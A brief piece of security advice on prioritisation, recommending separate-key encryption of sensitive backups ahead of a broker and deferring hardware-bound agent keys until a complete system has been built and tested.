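An organisation with large backups of sensitive data and few agents should put encryption with a separate key ahead of the broker, because a single stolen backup can expose every customer. Hardware-bound keys for agents can wait until somebody has built and tested a complete system.
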